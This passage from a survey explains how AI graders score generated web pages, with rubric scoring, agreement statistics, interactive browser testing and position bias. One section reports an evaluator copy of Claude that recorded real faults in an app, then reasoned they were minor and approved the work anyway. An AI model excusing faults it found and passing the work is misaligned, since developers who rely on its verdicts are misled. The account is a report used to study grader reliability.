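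Pruning relies on the grader judging the reference correctly. If the grader overlooks a feature that the reference has, pruning removes a valid item and no page gets credit for that feature. If it accepts a feature that the reference lacks, the item stays and faithful copies lose a mark for omitting that feature. Pruning also can't add items. They come from the written description, so a detail that appears only in the reference video goes unchecked.

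To grade a new page, the program loads it, runs a fixed script and records the result. The grader, Kimi-K2.5, receives the recording, the page's HTML and the whole rubric, and answers every item in one pass. The score is the share of items with a yes:

S = (number of satisfied items) / (number of items)

The grading prompts don't include a reference video, so the reference affects the score only through the rubric. The script tests scrolling and hovering but would probably never click the billing switch. If so, the grader would have to judge the switch from the code.

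Dai and colleagues compared this grader with human preferences on 50 tasks. Five interface experts looked at pairs of generated pages and picked the one closer to the reference video. Kimi-K2.5 scored the pages with the rubric, and the paper reports that its preference matched the experts' consensus in 96% of cases, or 48 of 50 if each task supplied one pair. This figure measures agreement on choices between two pages. It doesn't show that 96% of the individual yes-or-no answers were right, or that a page with a score of 80 deserves 80.

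| Grader, with code and video | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 58% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 58% | 86% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76% | 96% |
| Average | 64.0% | 86.7% |

The average of 86.7% is a better guide than the 96% to how another grader would perform with the same method. The 96% is the highest of nine results with the rubric (three graders, each given code, video or both) on the same 50 tasks, and the highest of nine results is usually partly luck. Even without accounting for that selection, 48 successes in 50 give a usual 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99%. The result also depends on how hard the pairs were, since choosing between a broken page and a good one is easy. Kimi-K2.5 also comes first, by less than a point, among the 19 models it grades, and graders sometimes favour their own output.

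The gain from the rubric is more convincing than any single figure because it appears for all three graders and all three kinds of evidence. Without the rubric, the graders also gave higher scores that were closer together, so good and mediocre models were hard to tell apart. But a rubric doesn't make up for missing evidence. Dai and colleagues warn that a grader with only the code may give high marks to a page that renders blank.

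### From screenshots to a score in RefCraft

RefCraft combines most of these ideas, and its grader's strictness affects how to read its results. The capture script loads the page in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel window and performs the planned clicks, typing, hovering and scrolling, aiming to collect five to ten distinct views. Besides using the narrow windows and the long unbroken string, it empties the lists on the page, then fills them with 300 entries, and inserts a mixture of East Asian characters and emoji. If a measurement fails, the program records it as unavailable and doesn't count it as a pass.

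Of the 12,082 scored items across the 300 tasks, ordinary code decides 1,540. Wang and colleagues give code every item that it can decide reliably, because VLM judgments can be too lenient. An item decided by code gets 0 or 1, which becomes 0 or 100 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the rest in batches of five, with a separate verdict for each item, on this scale:

- 0 (0 points): the feature is missing or clearly wrong, for example three cards where the request asks for four.
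- 1 (33 points): the direction is right but the details are off.
- 2 (67 points): there are only tiny flaws, such as a spacing error of a pixel or two.
- 3 (100 points): the required and observed values match exactly, and the evidence leaves no doubt.

The scale discourages lenient grading, but it also makes the pages look worse in the final scores than a customer would find them. A page that passed all its code checks and got a 2 on everything else would average about 71. GPT-6 Astra's item average, the highest of the nine models, is 75.7. Its overall score of 52.1 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean that half of its work is unusable.

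As before, the task score S is the smallest of the item average B, the core function score C and the reference score R, or of B and C alone if the task has no reference items. One of the core goals behind C is always that the page displays. To compute R, the grader averages the items within each reference group, then averages the groups, so a reference with two items counts as much as one with ten.

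This example shows how three pages might do on the request from the start of this section, with 12 rubric items and one group for each reference page. The first page stacks the cards in a column, while page A has them in a row. The second page's billing switch doesn't work. The third page has small flaws throughout.

| Rubric item | Decided by | Stacked cards | Dead switch | Small flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
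| Body text is at least 18 pixels | code | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing overflows on a phone | code | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A long unbroken string fits | code | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clicking the switch changes the page | code | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Yearly prices appear in the right format | VLM | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| Card buttons are easy to read | VLM | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Feature lists line up across cards | VLM | 100 | 100 | 67 |
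| The middle card stands out | VLM | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Three cards in a row (A, copy) | VLM | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| Switch sits where A has it (A, copy) | VLM | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| Green like B's, but calmer (B, adapt) | VLM | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| No hard shadows (B, invert) | VLM | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| **B**, the average of all items | | 83 | 81 | 78 |
| **C**, the weakest core goal | | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **R**, the average of the two groups | | 58 | 100 | 67 |
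| **S**, the smallest of the three | | 58 | 0 | 67 |

On the page with stacked cards, group A averages 17 and group B averages 100, which makes R 58. The three pages are nearly equal by the plain average, and the one with small flaws ranks last, though it ranks first by the minimum. Most customers would probably rank it first too, since it is the only page that has the requested layout and shows the yearly prices.

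Real results show the same pattern. Kimi K3 made a polished news page that met all its core goals and many rubric items, but it used one narrow column when the request called for two columns across the full width. Across all tasks, the models' item averages vary by only 14 points (61.5 to 75.7), while their overall scores vary by 33 (19.0 to 52.1). Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last despite a reference score of 65.0, because its core function score is only 33.4.

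Taking the minimum also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a page is perfect but the VLM wrongly gives 0 for "three cards in a row". The average falls only from 100 to 92, but R falls to 75 and lowers the task score too. If the capture script clicks beside the switch and the grader marks the switch as broken, a perfect page gets 0. A plain average would change little in either case, for the same reason that it changes little when a page has a real fault.

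### How closely the grader follows ten experts

To check the grader, Wang and colleagues had ten web developers independently evaluate each of 100 generated pages. They used the median of the experts' ratings as the human verdict on each item and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement rate, and c is the rate expected if each side assigned its verdicts at random while keeping its overall share of each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

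In the earlier example of ten pricing pages, the grader and the human agreed on 6, so p is 0.6. The grader accepted 7 pages and the human accepted 5. By chance, both would accept 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time and both would reject 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time, so c is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, much lower than the 60% agreement rate. A grader that accepts every page gets a kappa of 0, even if nine of the ten switches work and its agreement rate is 90%.

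Ratings from 0 to 3 need one more refinement, because giving a 2 where the expert gave a 3 is a smaller mistake than giving a 0. Weighted kappa counts disagreements by their size. *EverydayBench* (2026), which grades agents on everyday digital work, uses linear weights for this reason, so a difference of two levels counts twice as much as a difference of one. The formula becomes

κ = 1 − (average difference observed) / (average difference expected by chance)

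If the grader and the expert are 0.4 levels apart on average, and random pairing would put them 1.1 levels apart, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 1.1 = 0.64. RefCraft's overall result is also 0.64, though Wang and colleagues don't specify which weights they used.

| Items | Experts with one another (alpha) | Grader with the experts' median (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Visual attributes | 0.79 | 0.72 |
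| Interaction | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Visual style | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The middle column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that compares observed with expected disagreement among any number of raters. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, and the real gap is probably wider than it looks. The median of ten people's ratings varies less than one person's ratings, so agreeing with the median should be easier than agreeing with a single rater.

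Some of the shortfall on style is unavoidable because the experts also disagree most there. The strict scale may add to the shortfall, since "a warm, welcoming tone" has no exact value to match. Expert disagreement is a weaker explanation for interaction, where the experts agreed nearly as well as on the items overall, yet the grader's kappa is 0.15 below their alpha. Whether a control works is mostly a matter of fact, so the more likely cause is that the captured views and measurements don't always provide enough evidence to tell.

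Like the agreement rate, kappa can't show whether a grader's ratings tend to be too high or too low.

Other graders show similar agreement with people. In *WebRISE* (2026), which also grades generated pages, a visual grader had a kappa of 0.69 with the human majority on 300 samples, compared with 0.77 between two people. Its kappa was also 0.69 on the 120 samples judged on similarity to a reference page. *EverydayBench* found that its rubric grader agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63 against 0.64), but the comparison used only 72 rubric components, and the tasks ranged well beyond web pages.

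Scores for whole pages agree somewhat better than verdicts on single items. In RefCraft, the grader's task scores had a correlation of about 0.75 with the experts' average scores. Wang and colleagues also compared their ranking of models with the image-to-web-page leaderboard of Arena, a platform where people judge models' output. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.89:

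ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Nine models without ties can't produce 0.89, because the nearest possible values are 0.88 and 0.90, so the comparison probably covers fewer models or includes ties. With seven models, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give 0.89. The agreement is good but comes from a handful of models with large differences in quality. As with Design2Code's formulas, a grader can put models in nearly the right order and still misjudge many individual pages.

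### Grading without a reference

RefCraft has no single correct page, but it still uses the references to decide particular items. WebGen-V, by a different Wang and colleagues, drops the reference from grading altogether. It takes its instructions from real websites but deliberately removes the layout details so that models can design their own. Comparing the result with the original site would penalize a model for choosing a different layout.

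Their grader divides the page into sections. A program finds the large containers in the page's structure, merges those that overlap, and takes a screenshot of each resulting section. GPT-5 receives the screenshots with the extracted text and rates every section from 1 to 5 on nine measures. Three measures concern text (such as sufficient contrast), three concern images (such as sensible proportions), and three concern layout (such as even spacing). A section with a visible error can't score above 3.

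To test the grader, the researchers damaged pages on purpose by shrinking text, shifting elements or stretching images. Because they knew where each fault was, they could count how many the grader found and how many it imagined. They summarised the result as F1, which is high only if precision and recall both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Kind of fault | Whole page | By section |
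|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Layout | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Images and video | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The improvement probably occurs because models shrink or compress long screenshots, which makes small faults disappear. But the whole-page grader also received raw HTML, while the other received neatly extracted text, so cropping may not account for the entire gain. The test measures whether the grader finds planted faults. The researchers present it as evidence of consistency with human judgment, but a page without such faults can still be ugly.

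This kind of grader can score unusual designs fairly, but it can't check whether a page has the layout or colours that a user pointed to. None of the nine measures covers behaviour either, so a tidy pricing page could get a 5 in every section without anyone having clicked its switch.

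## Graders that operate the page

A working billing switch and a broken one look the same in a screenshot of the page when it first loads, so a grader that sees only this screenshot can't tell the two pages apart. If it accepts 70% of such pages, it accepts 70% of the broken ones and rejects 30% of the working ones. However strict the grader is, its false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%, as they would if it guessed at random.

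A second screenshot, taken after a click, can distinguish the two pages if the click landed on the switch and the page had time to change. An interactive grader therefore lets a model click, type and scroll in the running page before it judges. In *You Don't Know Until You Click*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared such a grader, AppEvalPilot, with two that did not interact with the page, using 49 generated applications that human testers had also scored. On average, a model that read only the code was about 2.8 times as far from the testers' scores as AppEvalPilot, and a model that saw only screenshots was about 3.3 times as far. The comparison slightly disadvantages the screenshot model, because its instructions asked about appearance.

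### A planner, an executor and a summariser

Li and colleagues divide interactive grading into three steps, and most other interactive graders do something similar. On the pricing page, the steps could go like this:

1. A planner reads the request and writes test cases, each with an action and an expected result, such as "click Yearly; the cards should show $100, $200 and $400".
2. An executor carries out each test. It looks at a screenshot, chooses an action, looks at the new screenshot and continues until it can report a result or runs out of steps.
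3. A summariser turns the reports into a score or verdict.

In their version, the plan is a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes from the request. The rubric has about 30 yes-or-no items on average: 4 about the purpose of the page, 16 about visible elements and 11 about behaviour. The executor is UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model trained to operate graphical interfaces. It can click, drag, type, scroll, press keys or wait five seconds. It gets 5 steps for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one, and must give a conclusion when it reaches the limit, even if the test is unfinished.

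The summariser is plain arithmetic. It calculates the share of items passed in each group and adds the shares with fixed weights:

score = 1 × purpose + 3 × visible elements + 2 × behaviour

If the dead switch makes the page fail one of 11 behaviour items, the page loses 2/11 of a point, or 3% of the maximum score of 6.

A model can also act as the summariser. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), a system for building complete websites, includes a prompt for grading the record of a test run from 1 to 5. A 5 means everything tested works exactly as expected, and a 4 means most functions work and only minor issues remain. A pricing page with a switch that does nothing fits neither description, but it would probably get a 4 if everything else worked.

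### How one mistake reaches the verdict

Each step can spoil a verdict in either direction:

| Step | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The test insists on the label "Yearly", but the page says "Annual" | A working switch fails |
| Planner | The test asks only whether the switch moves | A switch that slides without changing the prices passes |
| Planner | No test covers the switch | A dead switch goes unnoticed |
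| Executor | The click lands just beside the switch | A working switch fails |
| Executor | The screenshot comes before the new prices have faded in | A working switch fails |
| Executor | The model misreads an unchanged $10 as $100 | A dead switch passes |
| Summariser | An inconclusive test counts as a failure | A working switch fails |
| Summariser | One failed test disappears in an average | A page with a dead switch scores well |

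When a grader reports that a switch is broken, the switch may be faulty, the grader may have missed its click, or the test may have been unreasonable. A developer has to read the record of the run to find out which.

Mistakes also accumulate across steps. If each of three steps were right 90% of the time and any mistake spoiled the verdict, only about 73% of verdicts would be right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real pipelines can do better, since some mistakes are harmless or cancel out, but a grader that makes a single judgment has fewer chances to go wrong.

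### Clicking compared with reading the code

WebDevJudge-Unit, a set of 502 small cases that Li and colleagues built in late 2025, tests the executor almost in isolation. Each case includes the task and the expected result, so there is nothing to plan and only one result to report. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks for 105 requests, and people tried each task on a generated page. The task worked in 279 cases (56%) and failed in 223. In 36% of the failures, a control was present but did nothing, and in 31% it was missing. About 19 failures came from faulty tasks, including one that expected scrolling through a chat to log the user out.

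UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 tied at 75.1% agreement on these cases, with opposite kinds of error. The paper reports precision and recall but not how often each grader wrongly accepted or rejected a page. The figures in this table come from simple arithmetic on its results:

| Grader | Working cases rejected | Failing cases accepted | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, code only | 28 of 279 | 97 of 223 | 10.0% | 43.5% |
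| DeepSeek-V3, code only | 18 of 279 | 114 of 223 | 6.5% | 51.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, in the browser | 83 of 279 | 42 of 223 | 29.7% | 18.8% |

GPT-4.1, for example, had a recall of 90.0%, meaning that it accepted 251 of the 279 working cases. Its precision was 72.1%, meaning that 251 of the 348 cases it accepted were working and the other 97 were failures.

UI-TARS-1.5, which operated the page, wrongly accepted 19% of the failing cases, compared with about 44% for GPT-4.1, which didn't operate it. However, UI-TARS-1.5 also wrongly rejected 30% of the working cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1.

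The two graders tie only because of the mix of working and broken switches. At the same error rates, if 10 of 100 pricing pages had a working switch, GPT-4.1 would make about 40 mistakes and UI-TARS-1.5 about 20. If 90 of them worked, GPT-4.1 would make about 13 mistakes and UI-TARS-1.5 about 29. The interactive grader is therefore the better choice for a weak page generator, whose controls often fail, and the grader that reads code is better for a strong one. Both models are old, so the share of working switches at which the two kinds of grader tie could be quite different for current models.

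### Planning and execution errors

Li and colleagues tested the full pipeline on a harder task, predicting which of two pages experts preferred or whether they called a tie. The pipeline scored each page separately, and the prediction came from comparing the two scores. It agreed with the experts in 60.55% of cases, about the same as GPT-4.1 grading from the code and a screenshot. Agreement was 55.66% using only the behaviour items, 51.07% using only the visible elements and 39.45% using only the purpose items.

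The paper offers two explanations. One is brittle planning. People write vague requests, and the planner turns them into tests that are either too general to distinguish two pages or so specific that a page fails them over a harmless difference. The other is faulty execution, because the executor sometimes gets lost on the page or misinterprets what it finds.

The second explanation probably accounts for more of the gap. Two experts who used the same kind of machine-written rubric agreed about 90% of the time, so the plans were good enough for a person to use. But the experts were told to accept equivalent features and could use their own judgment where an item made no sense, while the executor had much less freedom to work around a bad plan.

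Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error more directly in *WebTestBench*. They gave models 100 generated web applications and the requests behind them. For each application, the model wrote its own checklist, operated the application and reported defects. The researchers compared these reports with a checklist that people had written and tested. "Positive" here means a defect, so a false positive is a working feature reported as defective.

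GPT-5.1 had the highest F1, at 26.4%. It found a third of the known defects, and about a quarter of the defects it reported were real. Every model's checklist left out at least a third of the human testers' items. The models covered about 80% of the items about stated functions but only about half of those about unstated constraints, such as the rule that two people can't book the same room at the same time.

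Kong and colleagues then gave the models the human checklist. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33.3% to 63.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 32.1% to 61.0%. Missing tests had therefore caused much of the poor performance, but GPT-5.1 still missed more than a third of the defects even with the checklist. The models often mistook a slow update for a fault, and they tended to pass an item when there was no clear evidence either way. The applications were harder than an average page because annotators kept revising them until they contained enough defects.

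Most of these models date from 2025, but newer results suggest that open-ended testing is still difficult. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (September 2026), models write Playwright code to control the browser and look for known bugs in 102 web projects. The researchers judged the best score far too low for unattended use. Some models also reported flaws that a user would barely notice.

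Models may not open the browser without an explicit instruction. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of bug discovery from October, normally tells models to try the software as a real user would. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna used the browser on 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. They read code and sent requests to the server instead. With the instruction, GLM 5.3's pass rate rose from 31.5% to 43.5%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose only from 39.5% to 42.0%, or five tasks.

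### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

A grader can test the switch correctly, see that it doesn't work and still accept the page. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described this problem in a system where one copy of Claude planned a complete application, another wrote it, and a third evaluated it by operating it through Playwright. The evaluator checked detailed criteria, including 27 for one game's level editor, and the work went back for revision if it scored below the threshold in any area.

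In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tried obvious actions but neglected unusual ones, so it missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from his own and changed the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, he considered its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

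The evaluator seems to have helped. When a single model built a game-making tool without it, the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls, and nothing on the screen showed why. The full system produced a playable game, but it also had a planner and cost over 20 times as much to run, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator.

This is one engineer's account, with no measured error rate. The prompt was tuned to one person's judgment, so it's hard to predict how well the evaluator would agree with anyone else. Still, the account identifies a source of false positives that better interaction with the page wouldn't remove, because the evaluator had already recorded the faults in its notes.

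### More detailed test plans

To avoid vague plans, AppEvalPilot has a model write 15 to 20 detailed test cases for each application, guided by a few human-written examples and knowledge of the type of software. The executor receives screenshots and a text description of the elements on the screen, and marks each test as passed, failed or uncertain. An uncertain result scores 0, the same as a failure.

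Bian and colleagues had three professional testers run the same test cases and, separately, check each application against its list of requested features. The table compares AppEvalPilot's results with those of two general systems for operating websites.

| Grader | Accuracy on test cases | Correlation with testers, test cases | Correlation with testers, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
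| Browser-Use with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| AppEvalPilot | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The accuracy figure is weak evidence that the planner tested the right things, because the testers carried out AppEvalPilot's own test cases. If AppEvalPilot never wrote a test for the switch, neither it nor the testers would have checked it. The correlation for features is better evidence that the plans covered what mattered, because the testers worked from the original feature list. The paper's conclusion also gives the accuracy as "up to 87%" without explaining the difference.

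Most of AppEvalPilot's errors seem to be wrong acceptances, whether its accuracy is 92% or 87%. It passed 74% of test cases on average, while the testers passed 65%. At 92% accuracy, only 8% of its verdicts are wrong, so nearly all of those must be wrong acceptances to produce a gap that large. At 87%, about 11 of every 13 errors would be. UI-TARS-1.5 has the opposite tendency, to reject working pages, so operating the page doesn't in itself make a grader too strict. AppEvalPilot took 9 minutes per application, compared with 13.5 for Browser-Use, and cost 77% less.

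He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, go further and leave most of the planning to people. Experts draft the tests from the requirements and design images, Claude Code turns the drafts into precise steps, and human reviewers check the result. Each test has an objective, a set of actions to follow and conditions for passing. For the billing switch, these might be:

- **Objective:** check that the page can show yearly prices.
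- **Actions:** find the control for the billing period and select yearly billing.
- **Conditions:** the three cards show $100, $200 and $400.

Prescribing the actions stops the executor from straying into other parts of the site or reaching the right result by a route the test doesn't allow. The conditions describe what a user can see, so a control labelled "Annual" can pass.

The tests form a directed graph, where an arrow from one test to another means the second relies on the state left by the first. For example, a test of the checkout page might need yearly billing to be selected already. The researchers divide the graph into short sequences, or workflows. They group tests of the same part of the site to avoid repeating setup, and separate tests of different parts so that a broken switch doesn't also make the shopping cart tests fail. At each test, the executor receives the objectives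 and actions of the earlier tests in the sequence, which show how the page reached its current state.

People checked 250 of these tests and found that the executor, GLM-4.6V, had judged 218 correctly (87.2%). He and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 errors were wrong acceptances. They also reran the evaluation of complete websites with GPT-5 Mini as the executor. Average scores were almost identical, at 31.36 and 31.67 out of 100, partly because opposite differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-5 Mini scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's sites 2.0 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2.1 points higher. The ranking of the three tested models stayed the same.

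### A newer model in the browser

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best recent evidence on a stronger executor. In its benchmark, models extend 32 web applications through a series of requests. After each request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 operates the application and marks every test as passed, partly passed or failed. Sonnet uses the WebVoyager method, which labels the elements on each screenshot so that the model can select them by label. Clicks that narrowly miss their target should therefore be rarer than with UI-TARS-1.5, which must give the coordinates of each click.

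Engineers labelled 300 of these test runs without seeing the grader's verdicts:

| Human label | Grader: failed | Grader: partly passed | Grader: passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Partly passed | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Passed | 4 | 4 | 204 |

The two sides gave the same verdict in 87.7% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.78. The counts show that the grader gave a full pass to 7 of the 62 failed tests (11%), or to 17 of 88 (19%) if partial passes also count as failures. It gave less than a full pass to 8 of the 212 tests that deserved a full pass (4%). Its rate of wrong rejections was therefore far below UI-TARS-1.5's 30% in the 2025 cases, and its rate of wrong acceptances was similar or somewhat lower.

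The newer model accounts for only part of the improvement, because the tests were also easier to carry out. After inspecting about 200 earlier runs, Nukrai and colleagues excluded hovering, dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation, which the grader couldn't handle reliably. They also limited each test to about six operations and put any data it needed into the original request. On a pricing page, this grader would work well for testing a billing switch, but a slider for the number of users would need another form of testing.

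The human labels may also make the grader look more accurate than it is. For 261 runs, the engineers judged from the grader's own screenshots and recorded actions, and they agreed with it 95.0% of the time. If those screenshots didn't show a fault, both the grader and the engineers would have missed it. For the other 39 runs, the screenshots weren't enough, so the engineers opened the application themselves, and they agreed with the grader only 38.5% of the time. Lower agreement is natural for these runs because they were the most ambiguous, but they account for 24 of the 37 disagreements.

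The grader was slightly lenient on tests that connected two features, such as selecting yearly billing and then checking the total at checkout. It gave these tests an average score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the engineers gave them 0.72 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.01 to 0.09). On tests of a single new feature, the averages were almost equal.

Nukrai and colleagues also repeated some tests after later requests had changed the application. Of the tests that had passed before, 94.8% passed again, and 21.0% of those that had failed now passed in full. Some of the changed results were real regressions and repairs, and others came from the grader judging the same behaviour differently, but the published figures don't separate the two. A developer who sees the verdict on the switch change between versions would have to try the switch to find out which had happened.

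## How far model-based graders agree with people, and where they lean

Li and colleagues' main test, WebDevJudge, measures how often graders prefer the same page as people do. It is useful because 17 models and one interactive pipeline judged the same pairs of pages. Li and colleagues also built their 502 small cases to find out why graders go wrong.

### Where the human labels come from

The pairs come from a public collection of 10,501 requests, each with pages by two models and a user's vote for the better one. Li and colleagues removed duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests, and requests that called for little interaction, which left 2,460. They then ran the pages, dropped pairs in which either page failed to load or was blank, and sampled 700 of the remaining 1,713. A final manual check left 654 pairs.

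The researchers replaced the users' votes, which were hard to reproduce. When two of the researchers relabelled 100 pairs, they agreed with the original voters only 53% of the time. They agreed with each other 65% of the time, and 92% of the time on a set of 50 pairs with a written rubric. Writing a rubric by hand took about 20 minutes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Agreement using its rubrics was 90% in the trial and 89.7% in a final check of the finished labels.

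The annotation guidelines probably helped too. Annotators were told to put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was about design, to use looks to choose between two pages that both worked well, and to avoid ties. These rules make the labels consistent, but they also define "better" mostly as doing more of what the request asked. The labels are a good measure of that, but a weaker measure of which page an ordinary visitor would like.

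The first page is labeled better in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and 109 are ties. A grader that always chose the second page would agree with the labels 42% of the time.

### Seventeen models on the same pairs

In single grading, a model sees the request, the page's code and, if it can read images, a screenshot of the opening view. It rates 13 criteria from 1 to 5, and the page with the higher total wins. In pairwise grading, the model sees both pages at once and rates them side by side. This table gives the agreement rates for some of the models:

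| Grader | Single | Pairwise | Pairwise, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| People | | 84.6% | |

The best grader, GPT-4.1 in pairwise grading, agreed with the labels in 70.34% of cases, compared with 84.56% for people. Larger models did better than small ones, but agreement levelled off at around 70% for the strongest models.

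Ties account for much of the shortfall. GPT-4.1 matched the labels on 455 of the 545 pairs with a winner but only 5 of the 109 ties, or 460 of 654 pairs overall. It missed so many ties partly because of the scoring rule, under which a page wins if its total is more than one point higher. Two totals out of 65 will seldom be within one point of each other. But even on pairs with a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong page about one time in six. Annotators using a rubric disagreed on about one in twenty such pairs.

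Every model did better in pairwise grading than in single grading. Li and colleagues report an average gain of over 8 points, and their full results table shows about 10. They attribute the gain to models lacking a stable idea of what a 3 or a 4 means, which single grading requires. When comparing two pricing pages, a grader only has to notice that one has code for its billing switch and the other doesn't.

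Yes-or-no rubric items make up part of the difference. In single grading, they raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 60.9% to 65.0% and DeepSeek-V3's from 59.9% to 66.3%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the graders used the same rubrics as the annotators who made the labels. In pairwise grading, written criteria hardly changed agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the labels 70.0% of the time when it only named the better page and 70.2% when it rated all 13 criteria.

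That pattern may also explain why a rubric helped WebVR's graders so much. They scored each page separately, and a rubric helps most with that kind of scoring.

However, pairwise grading takes more judgments. Scoring eight attempts at the pricing page individually takes eight, while comparing every pair takes 28.

### What graders lose without the code or the screenshot

Li and colleagues also gave five vision-language models only part of the evidence. The average agreement rates were:

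| Evidence | Single | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Opening screenshot only | 53.7% | 60.3% |
| Code only | 56.4% | 66.8% |
| Both | 55.6% | 68.1% |

In pairwise grading, removing the code lowered the models' performance by 7.8 points on average, and removing the screenshot lowered it by 1.3. In single grading, three of the five models did slightly better without the screenshot than with it.

A grader may still need screenshots. The test mostly rewards knowing what the pages do, because only 3 of the 13 criteria concern the interface's appearance and the labels put function first. The researchers' loading checks also discarded 747 of 2,460 pairs (30%), many of which contained a page whose code looked fine but didn't run. Screenshots matter most for such pages, because a grader with only the code would have trouble judging them.

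This result is a concern for graders that check appearance, because a model given both the code and the rendered page seems to rely mainly on the code. If the style sheet of a pricing page contains a rule named "highlighted-card", the model may report that the middle card stands out even though another rule overrides the colour. It is safer to judge appearance from the rendered page alone and to judge function separately, with the code or a record of clicks. One way to test a grader for this fault is to change the rendered page without changing the names in its code, and count how often the verdict changes.

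### Newer graders on other tests

WebDevJudge's published results cover models from 2024 and 2025. Evaluations from 2026 suggest that graders have improved, but they ask different questions.

*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for front-end coding, compares an automated grader with people on 726 criteria from 30 problems. Two people labelled each criterion and a third settled their disagreements. The grader matched the human verdict on 83.47% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.65, close to RefCraft's 0.64. A pass-or-fail verdict is easier to match by chance than a choice of one page, the other or a tie, so the 83% is not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 70% in WebDevJudge. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If GPT-4.1 chose each page about equally often and rarely called a tie, its kappa was about 0.5, so the JoyFrontBench grader still agreed with people more than GPT-4.1 did, but the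 difference is smaller than it looks from the percentages.

*AgentHorizon* (2026) tests graders on records of models operating a computer rather than on web pages, but the graders make similar judgments about whether a series of actions worked. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successful runs that the grader accepts and the share of failed runs that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. When they could inspect the record with tools, GPT-5.5 reached 80.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 76.0%. The tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%.

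### Position

A pairwise grader should prefer the same page whichever one comes first. Li and colleagues swapped the pages and asked three models again. With no written criteria, the results were:

| Grader | Same verdict after the swap | Leaned to the first page | Leaned to the second page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |

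Between 83% and 90% of verdicts stayed the same when the two pages were swapped, with or without the 13 criteria. The criteria prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, but the bias remained. It wasn't confined to close calls, since ties were no more common than wins or losses among the pairs with unstable verdicts. The direction of the bias can also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first page when it simply named a winner, but slightly favoured the second when it rated the criteria.

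This problem barely shows in the agreement rates. Swapping the order of the pages changed the rates by at most 1.5 points, because the better page came first about as often as second and the errors cancelled out. The errors wouldn't cancel out in a benchmark that always put the same model's page second. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, that model would win the 15.8% of pairs in which the grader picks whichever page comes second.

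A common remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. On WebDevJudge, this lowered GPT-4.1's agreement with people from 70.3% to 68.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 67.1% to 64.4% when they used the criteria. Most pairs have a winner, so when the grader picks a different page in each order, one of its two verdicts is usually right, and calling a tie replaces a right answer about half the time. The remedy still makes sense for someone who would rather have no verdict than one that depends on the order.

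### Literal reading

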